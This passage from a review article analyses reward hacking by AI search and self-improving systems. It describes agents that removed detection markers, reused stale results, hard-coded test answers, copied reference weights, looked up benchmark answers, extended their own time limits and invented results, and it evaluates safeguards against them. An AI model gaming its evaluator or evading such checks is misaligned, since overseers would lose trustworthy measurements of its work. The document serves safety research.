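| Self-Taught Optimizer | the sandbox setting | yes, in one version | a text search of 10,000 edits per model | in under 0.5% of single edits |
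| AI Scientist | a time limit | no ban in the released prompts | not reported | not reported |
| AI CUDA Engineer | old results left in memory | in effect, since kernels had to compute the answer | outside users ran the kernels | within two days of publication |
| AlphaEvolve | straight lines between points in a score | no ban reported | the score beat a proven minimum | "soon", with no figure |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | markers that a detector needed | yes | researchers read the recorded code changes | second edit |
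| Codex, writing a C compiler | visible tests, whose answers it stored | in effect, since the task was to write a compiler | held-out tests and manual inspection | after it had written a real compiler |

### Whether, which and when

By 2024, published accounts of such exploits went back four decades, so researchers had good reason to expect some exploit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers evidently expected one, because they took precautions against it.

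It was much harder to predict which exploit would occur. Two groups used language models to search for programs for the same task, Cloudcast, in which the goal is to broadcast data across a network at low cost. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found programs that misstated the network's prices. The evaluator used the submitted prices instead of the real ones, so it scored these programs' plans at a fraction of their true cost. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a program that searched the running software for the evaluator's functions and tried to use them to test plans and keep the best. Checking the prices would have stopped the first exploit but not the second. The groups used different models, which may be why they found different exploits.

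The Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial exception. Its designers had named the markers as something to protect, but they apparently did not foresee that the agent would remove them while reorganising its logs.

Nobody could have predicted which runs would end in an exploit, either, because runs with the same search method, model and evaluator could end differently. Oved and colleagues ran three search methods 40 times each on a task about scheduling database transactions. In 3 of the 120 runs, the best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and one such program scored about five times the baseline. The other 117 runs ended with a program that did the job.

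A long stretch of good behaviour also doesn't rule out a later exploit. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier reinforcement-learning experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

### How search amplifies a rare edit

Suppose that one edit in 100 is an exploit with a high score. The chance that 80 independent edits include at least one is

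1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55

Even designers who knew this rate could not predict when the first exploit would appear. On average it would appear at the 100th edit, but there is about a 5% chance of an exploit within the first five edits and about a 5% chance of none in the first 298.

Selection then makes the exploit more common. Suppose an archive holds a chain of 20 agents that do not exploit the objective, each with a score of 0.4 and one working child, and the last one's child is an exploit with a score of 0.9. If the system drew parents uniformly at random, it would pick the exploit about 5% of the time. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule gives the exploit a weight of 0.98 and each of the others 0.13, which raises its chance of being picked to about 27%.

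*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit could dominate parent selection and make the rest of a search meaningless. Oved and colleagues observed something close to this in their worst transaction-scheduling run, where the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit and over a third of all candidates had the score that exploit produced.

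The 55% figure depends on the edits being independent. If one evaluator in ten has a flaw that 10% of edits exploit, and the other nine have no flaw, the average rate is still 1%, but a search of 80 edits has only about a 10% chance of containing an exploit. A search that does contain one will probably contain several. An average rate from other tasks therefore does little to predict how often edits will exploit a new evaluator.

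Even without an archive, sampling many programs independently and keeping the highest scorer amplifies exploits, as does repeating a whole search and keeping the best result. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit, as in the transaction-scheduling runs, the chance that at least one of 40 runs does so is about 64%. An archive also lets the search build on an exploit it has found.

### Indirect control in open-ended search

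Four years before the AI Scientist, one of its future authors had helped write a paper on the safety of such systems. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argued that open-ended search creates a tension between creativity and control, because designers influence its products only indirectly. They separate three things that can come apart:

- the ideal objective, which is what the designer wants, including safety;
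- the explicit incentives, which are what the search actually rewards;
- the agent incentives, which are what an agent produced by the search pursues, if it can learn.

Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution. It rewards survival and reproduction, but humans pursue things like food and sex, which once served those ends and now often do not. A designer who wanted evolution to produce intelligence would have had to get it indirectly, by rewarding something else. They compare the designer's role to regulating an economy rather than designing a product.

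The paper also gives reasons to doubt that anyone could predict the outcome. Small early differences can have large effects later, and a feature that evolved for one purpose can take on another. But it suggests that open-ended search may have regularities that designers could learn to use, and notes that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. It makes few confident recommendations, which was reasonable given how little evidence there was.

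One of its proposed experiments would directly test whether people can predict which exploits occur and when. Researchers would run a search for a while, save its state, and resume it several times with different random seeds. If the continuations found similar exploits at similar times, a few trial runs could show designers what to expect. The repeated runs by Oved and colleagues are a rough substitute, although each started from scratch.

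The paper's point about indirect incentives only partly fits the cases in the table. The Darwin Gödel Machine selected on benchmark scores, a fairly direct attempt to measure what its designers wanted. Its exploit came from a gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives, which Ecoffet and colleagues also find in ordinary optimisation. Their argument gives good reason to expect exploits, but it doesn't show that open-ended search produces more of them than ordinary optimisation does.

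*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), a position paper that builds on this work, adds that constraints that work early on may fail as the system changes. If so, designers would have to keep updating their predictions during a run.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy reward is safe to optimise at all. In their setting, an environment has finitely many states and actions, and the reward depends only on the current state and action. The value of a policy π is then

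J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. The sum runs over all states and actions.

Their first theorem applies when the available policies include an open set, meaning all sufficiently small adjustments to some policy. An unhackable proxy must then rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Because J is linear in F, if the two rewards favour different directions of change, some small adjustment raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid this, because they also include an open set.

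The second theorem is more encouraging. For a finite set of policies, every true reward has a proxy that cannot be hacked, does not give all policies the same value, and does not copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With two policies, for instance, a proxy can only match the true ranking, reverse it or rank the policies equally, so no useful simplification exists.

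A system that edits programs of limited length has only finitely many to choose from, so the second theorem is more relevant. It doesn't help designers much, since it guarantees that a safe proxy exists without showing that a given benchmark is one. The proof also starts from the true reward, which the designers of these systems cannot write down.

The first theorem doesn't imply that a search will find an exploit either. It shows that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but the search may never reach them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which a search is unlikely to find. Results are less bleak under weaker definitions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the definition from *Correlated Proxies*,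 which compares the outcome with that of a base policy. The 2025 paper proves, under its own assumptions, that its repair method produces proxies that are not hackable in that sense.

### Whether an automatic check can judge every self-modification

Even a perfectly specified goal might be impossible to check. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate, a procedure that compares the current program with a proposed replacement and must always finish with "accept" or "reject". A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

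Their first theorem says that no gate can be both. In the proof, a program has a true score of 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. Let p be a program with a score of 0, and let q be a program that does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the pair (p, q), which includes its own code.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

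The program q is no better than p if the gate accepts it, and a real improvement if the gate rejects it. A standard result in computability theory guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

The second theorem covers an easier task, in which a search procedure only has to return one improvement from a stream of proposals whenever the stream contains one. No such procedure can succeed in every case, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals. The generator can put a program like q first and follow it with proposals that are no better than p. The first theorem also applies to a gate that makes random choices, if its chance of error is at most one in three.

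Both theorems assume that programs may run for any length of time, that a proposal can depend on the gate's decision, and that one procedure must handle every program. They do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and so is one that demands a proof, like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, although Moser and colleagues show that a gate demanding proof misses infinitely many improvements. They also concede that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem, so it matters mainly for its application.

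Recent self-improving systems run under time limits and consider finitely many candidates. A third theorem shows that the guarantees hold again in this setting. If a search procedure runs each of B proposals for at most T steps, and the time spent generating each one is also limited, it will find an improvement in the time-limited score whenever one of those proposals offers it. The program q no longer breaks the guarantees, because it would have to run the whole search procedure, which takes more than T steps.

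The impossibility theorems therefore don't explain the exploits in the table. The Cloudcast program that searched for its own evaluator came closest to q, but its search was aimed at a better score, not at contradicting a verdict.

Moser and colleagues' result on repeated updates is more relevant. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, but all too slowly to count under the time limit. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another that was still slow. This raises the measured score by one and lowers the true score by one, so after five updates both are 5. The gate has worked correctly each time, and no program has referred to itself or tried to deceive anyone. As in most of the cases, the evaluator failed to measure something that mattered.

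### The argument of *AI Finds A Way*

Dharna and colleagues argue more broadly, from 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new accounts from the researchers involved, that optimisation produces exploits and discoveries for the same reason. A search that rewards results can keep a strategy no human has used, whether it is a brilliant solution or a way round the task. They also argue that language models have not removed the problem, and that the models' greater capability can make it worse.

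In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a discovery, move 37, that broke such basic conventions that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. A good discovery and an error can therefore look alike at first, even to experts.

AlphaGo's objective was to win, which was what its designers wanted, so a strange move that won was a success. But a strange kernel with a high score needs further testing, because it might pass the correctness check and still be useless.

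The argument is a good general reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't predict which ones will occur. Dharna and colleagues conclude that safe deployment cannot be guaranteed if AI can get round guardrails in creative ways. Their examples support this as a warning but, like those in the 2018 collection on digital evolution, don't show how often AI does this. Many of the anecdotes also come from reinforcement learning, not open-ended search, which suggests that optimisation is enough to produce such behaviour.

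### Whether these were just ordinary bugs

A less dramatic explanation is that the evaluators had ordinary bugs, and that open-endedness contributed little to the problem. Programmers are familiar with old results left in memory, mismatched array shapes and loose tolerances, and could fix most of them in a few lines of code once they knew about them.

If this reading is right, exploits should depend mainly on the evaluator. Oved and colleagues provide a useful test because they ran the same three search methods with the same model on five tasks, then checked whether the best program in each run had actually done the task.

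| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM (scheduling requests to language models) | serving 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Transaction scheduling | placing 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | false prices | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem (spacing out points) | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

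The evaluators for the last two tasks checked the output themselves, and no exploits appeared in those tasks. This supports the deflationary reading, but the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, geometry problems may offer fewer loopholes than simulations of computer systems.

Exploits also occur without an archive. OpenAI's o3 copied the reference weights in single runs on RE-Bench, and the Self-Taught Optimizer's models removed the sandbox in single edits. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of ordinary programming problems modified to make cheating possible, also found models that hard-coded the answers to tests.

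The type of search seems to matter less than the model. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues compared a branching tree search, a single chain of revisions, and a chain that kept its best version. All three left large gaps between scores on visible and held-out tests. Keeping the best version produced the largest gap for OpenAI's Codex, and the tree search produced the largest for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. However, these gaps include failures that were not exploits, and none of the three methods was open-ended. The tree search expanded the highest-scoring candidate rather than seeking variety.

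Coding errors explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's exploit less well, because the weakness was the agent's access to the markers. Even so, open-ended search may not have been necessary, since an agent that edited its own code in a single chain of revisions could have made the same two changes.

Calling the flaws ordinary bugs explains why exploits happen, but it doesn't help designers foresee a particular one. The designers of the AI CUDA Engineer would presumably have fixed the memory flaw if they had known about it.

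No published study seems to have compared how often exploits occur with and without open-ended search while keeping the model, evaluator and budget the same. Oved and colleagues came close when they compared evolutionary search with independent sampling and checked programs from both, but they published exploit counts only for the evolutionary runs. Their results show that selection can spread an exploit through a population, but not whether evolution finds exploits more often than sampling.

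A fair comparison would also have to give evolution and independent sampling the same amount of computation. Oved and colleagues found that one evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as one independent sample. With the same number of tokens, sampling would get about six times as many chances to find an exploit, but evolution could build on the ones it found. Either method could end up with more exploits, so researchers would need to measure separately how often each method first finds an exploit and how far that exploit spreads.

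## Safeguards that have been tested

Designers can rarely predict which exploit a search will find, so the most useful safeguards also work against exploits nobody has thought of. Most tests so far have used a list of known exploits or a single attempt per task, and few have taken place during a long search.

### Limits on execution

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, like the AI Scientist, takes a research idea to a finished paper, but with much tighter limits on the code it writes. Each experiment runs in its own container, which the system deletes afterwards. The container has 8 GB of memory, no administrator rights and a time limit, by default between five and ten minutes. It has network access while it installs software and fetches data, but firewall rules cut the connection before the experiment starts.

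Before the code runs, a checker also scans it for forbidden calls, such as Python's os.system, and for imports outside an approved list. Depending on the violation, it blocks the code or only logs a warning. Experiments report their results through a read-only module, so the generated code cannot redefine how the system records them.

These rules would probably have dealt with most of the AI Scientist's odd behaviours:

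| AI Scientist episode | Relevant rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relaunching itself | ban on os.system, memory and time limits | stops the call, or contains the copies if the checker misses it |
| Saving a checkpoint at every update | time limit | reduces the damage, but there is no storage quota |
| Extending its time limit | time limit on the container | an edit to the experiment file does not change it |
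| Importing unfamiliar libraries | approved list | blocks or logs the import |
| Leaking later characters into predictions | none | no effect |
| Inventing a table of results | register of measured values | rejects the paper |

Without a storage quota, the checkpoints could still fill a disk, though writing a terabyte in ten minutes would require about 1.7 GB per second, which is faster than many disks can write.

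Liu and colleagues did not test their system without its sandbox, so most of this table is a prediction from the rules. They did test the register in the last row. The register stores every value the experiments produce, and the system rejects a paper if a number in its abstract, experiments or results matches none of them. Three of 10 papers received a passing score with this check and five of 10 without it, but three of those five contained numbers that no experiment had produced. The test covered only ten topics, but it is direct evidence that the register stopped invented results.

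The register can't detect when a real measurement is meaningless. In one run, the system compared eight ways of doing cross-validation, a method for choosing between models, and all eight showed exactly zero bias. The experiment was broken, but the zeros passed the check because they were real measurements. Results from an experiment that leaked test answers would also pass.

Network limits can also stop agents from looking up answers. According to NIST, the US standards institute, Scale AI caught models searching the internet for the answers to benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, where many of those benchmarks are stored, lowered the models' performance by about 15%, though some of that drop may have come from losing legitimate information. AutoResearchClaw gives agents network access while they fetch data, so they could fetch answers as well.

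### Protecting the evaluator

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two protections for machine-learning tasks in which the evaluation code sits in the agent's workspace. The first scores the trained model with an untouched copy of the evaluation code from outside the workspace, so the agent can still edit its own copy without affecting the score. The second denies the training code access to the test data and labels.

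There were three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and classifying the sentiment of sentences. A scripted attacker tried both to change the evaluation code and to read the test data. In separate runs, two ordinary agents received only a request to improve the score. The results were the same for both language models in the study:

| Protection | Attacker changed the score | Attacker read test data | Ordinary runs compromised |
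|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Untouched evaluation code | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No access to test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result for the attacker is clear but unsurprising, because the script used exactly the two methods that the protections block. It shows that both protections work as intended and that neither can replace the other, but not how well they would work against an agent looking for a third method. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge, for example, that their file monitoring can miss a read by a separate process.

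The 50% rate for ordinary agents is a poor guide to current systems. The models were TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a version of Qwen (7 billion), both very small by 2026 standards. Any edit to the evaluation script counted as attempted tampering, regardless of its purpose. The rate was exactly 50% for each model, and each of the two agents accounted for half of the runs, which is what we would see if one agent edited the script every time and the other never did.

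Locking the evaluation code against changes would not have prevented the best-known exploits in this area. The Darwin Gödel Machine bypassed checks it could not access, and the AI CUDA Engineer's evaluator accepted wrong answers even though its code had not been changed. A weak evaluator needs better tests, such as those in robust-kbench, because locking it leaves its weaknesses in place.

### Detecting exploits in finished code

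Another approach is to let agents work freely and inspect what they submit. *EvilGenie* compared two ways of inspecting submissions, a language model judge and held-out tests, on 154 hard programming problems. Agents worked in a folder with the problem, a test script and most of the test cases, so they could easily hard-code answers or edit the tests. The researchers held out 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem, and people reviewed the submissions that the automatic methods flagged.

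On the 145 problems with a clear specification, GPT-5 missed no known hack and wrongly flagged one honest submission. However, the published percentages imply that the submissions used to test the judges included only four clear-cut hacks, and catching all four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%. Hacks that no method flagged could also have gone unnoticed. On the other nine problems, where the tests contradicted the specification or rejected valid answers, GPT-5 missed two hacks and wrongly flagged two honest submissions.

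*EvilGenie* also notes that judges have done substantially worse on SWE-bench, which uses larger codebases. The contest problems in *EvilGenie* have solutions short enough for a judge to read in full, but self-improving agents edit much larger programs. In the audit of agent harnesses, for example, a cheap judge detected only about three quarters of the planted tampering.

Held-out tests were worse than the judge at identifying hacks. Of the fourteen submissions that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one, seven were hacks, three were partial solutions that happened to suit the visible tests, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other partial solutions passed both sets of tests. Some hacks failed the visible tests, so checking only the submissions that passed them would have missed those hacks.

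*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on larger software, with 102 tasks from ten codebases in which an agent must make existing code faster. Shetty and Jain (2025) later added HackDetector, which uses GPT-5 to judge whether an agent's solution is a hack. HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, a human expert's solution, the agent's solution and written criteria. It queries GPT-5 several times independently and takes the majority verdict.

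On average, HackDetector classified 30% of attempts as hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Some agents stored the results of earlier calls, some fitted their code to the data in the tests, and others deleted features to save time. A stricter speed requirement lowered the hack rate, because crude tricks often weren't fast enough.

Majority voting helps only if the verdicts are wrong in different cases. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. But five verdicts from the same model on the same evidence will share many errors, so the real gain is probably smaller. Shetty and Jain refined the criteria by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand, which is a good way to reduce false alarms but reveals little about the hacks that HackDetector missed.

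The expert's solution probably helps the judge a great deal, because it provides a real improvement to compare with a suspicious shortcut. No such reference exists when a system is searching for something nobody has made before.

### Why a search still needs held-out tests

Held-out tests can still be useful in a search, despite *EvilGenie*'s results. The benchmark measures whether an agent cheated, whereas a search compares programs to find the better one. The four honest programs that failed a held-out test were false alarms for *EvilGenie*, but they were also slow or wrong, so a search would be right to score them lower. Hacks that fail the visible tests matter less in a search because their low scores make them unlikely to be selected. NIST similarly argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model meant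 to do.

Reading a program's code also cannot show whether its score was due to luck. Suppose a search produces 100 equally good programs, each with a 60% chance of passing any given test, and scores each on its own 100 random tests. The best score will be about 72% on average. A judge would correctly find no cheating in the winning program, but it would score only about 60% on new tests. A judge could likewise approve a legitimate kernel that is faster when tested alone but not when used in a complete network.

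*EvilGenie* points out that held-out tests usually cost less than a model judge and are less vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in a submission gives instructions to the model reading it. It suggests using the tests as a first filter to reduce calls to a judge.

Held-out tests miss exploits of any flaw they share with the evaluator, and a test is no longer held out once the search uses it to select versions. Designers therefore need one hidden set for selecting versions and another that they use only after the search ends.

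In the retrospection experiments, the reviewing model's verdicts did not affect the score. If a search uses a judge's verdicts to select programs, the judge becomes part of the evaluator, and the search may find programs that the judge wrongly approves.

### Evaluators that change during the search

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluators improve along with the agents they judge. Each version in the archive contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge their work, and a meta agent that can edit all of them. Only the outer code for scoring and scheduling stays fixed.

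The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, such as a paper reviewer, which judges all the agents' work during the epoch.
2. The search meanwhile develops new evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the frozen one only if it does better on those examples.
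4. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator and rescores earlier versions when the search returns to them.

The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy. For an evaluator that has judged S examples correctly and F incorrectly, the estimate is

B = the 5th percentile of the Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution

An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples scores about 0.53, and one that is right on 70 of 100 scores about 0.62. The second would rank higher despite its lower success rate, because there is more evidence that it is good.

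Iacob and colleagues also prove a simple guarantee. Let Q be an evaluator's exact accuracy on the full set of examples. If every estimate is within η of the exact value and the evaluator with the highest estimate wins, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

With estimates accurate to within 3 percentage points, a replacement could be at most 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaced. The guarantee covers only accuracy on these examples.

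Deleting the old scores addresses a problem from the permission-check experiments, where outdated results kept unsafe programs selected. The deletion had a large effect here. Keeping the old scores left the ranking of agents almost unchanged after a new evaluator took over, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90.

The baseline was a similar search with a fixed evaluator:

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator |
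|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software tasks), share passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, share passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Generated papers that model reviewers accepted | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Olympiad proofs, average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The DeepSWE result is the most convincing, because the benchmark's own tests measured it on tasks held out from the search. The changing evaluator in that experiment was a code reviewer that supplemented those tests. But each row compares only one run of each method, so luck could explain the smaller differences. The proof result also took about four times as many search tokens, and its difference is small relative to the statistical error.

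It is unclear whether the papers improved, because all the reviewers were language models and they disagreed with each other. One accepted 2% of the papers behind the 38.8% figure, and another accepted 81%.

### Exploiting the ground-truth check

The check in step 3 can itself be exploited, because it catches only flaws that affect the examples with known answers. For example, the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones, yet it was more accurate on the labelled papers than the fairer reviewer that Iacob and colleagues eventually developed. A check based only on that accuracy would have selected the biased reviewer.

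To correct the bias, the researchers collected the AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI-written and human-written papers and was still 80% accurate on the labelled papers. But this method assumes that the old reviewer should have rejected all the AI-written papers it accepted, even if some were good. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody had measured.

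Worse flaws are possible in principle. For example, a reviewer could accept every paper that contains a certain phrase. If none of the labelled papers contained the phrase, this flaw would not affect the reviewer's accuracy on the check, but a writing agent could get every paper accepted by using it. Reviewers and the agents they judge develop in the same workspace, where a single edit can affect both. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared.

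Repeated selection on the same examples also favours evaluators that happen to do well on them. Iacob and colleagues limited this by showing the meta agent only results from separate training data and by keeping a final test set out of the search. However, the final test set contains the same kind of example, so it would not reveal the phrase either.

### What the safeguards cost

Hidden checks take away information that an honest agent needs. *EvilGenie*'s test script shows the input that failed, the program's output and the expected answer. These details help an agent fix a bug or hard-code the answer. Returning only a score makes both harder, though Anthropic's research agents still recovered labels from a score alone.

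AutoResearchClaw shows how an uninformative check can block ordinary work. In one set of experiments, 11 of 13 failed runs ended at the stage that prevents a paper from being written without usable results. The causes included missing software, data that would not load in the sandbox and experiments too ambitious for the time available. Liu and colleagues propose letting the system write a draft anyway and state the cause in its header and limitations.

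Protection also takes computing time. Scoring with untouched evaluation code increased the median run time of Atinafu and Cohen's ordinary agents by about 25% to 31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, turning on both protections increased it by only about 2%.

Judges cost money for every submission they check, and false alarms can outnumber real detections when cheating is rare. *EvilGenie* cites a judge METR used that missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. METR had found hacks in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs. At those rates, the judge would catch about 15 of the hacks and wrongly flag about 35 honest runs. Discarding every flagged run would mostly throw away honest work, possibly including real discoveries that look strange. People can review the flagged runs instead, but that takes time.

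More human involvement does not always help. Liu and colleagues tested AutoResearchClaw with scripted expert comments in place of live reviewers. With comments at six important decisions, seven of the eight papers it completed received a passing score. When the script intervened at all 23 stages, mostly to approve them, five of ten papers passed. These scores measure the quality of the papers, not how many exploits the reviews caught.

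A fixed evaluator is easier to protect than a changing one, but it limits what a search can improve. It can't reward a quality it doesn't measure, and it stops distinguishing between versions once they all score near the maximum. On DeepSWE, the search with a fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents, while the search with a changing evaluator continued to improve. The Red Queen Gödel Machine only partly removes this limit, because it still chooses evaluators by their agreement with fixed labels. A reviewer with better judgment than the people who labelled the papers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.
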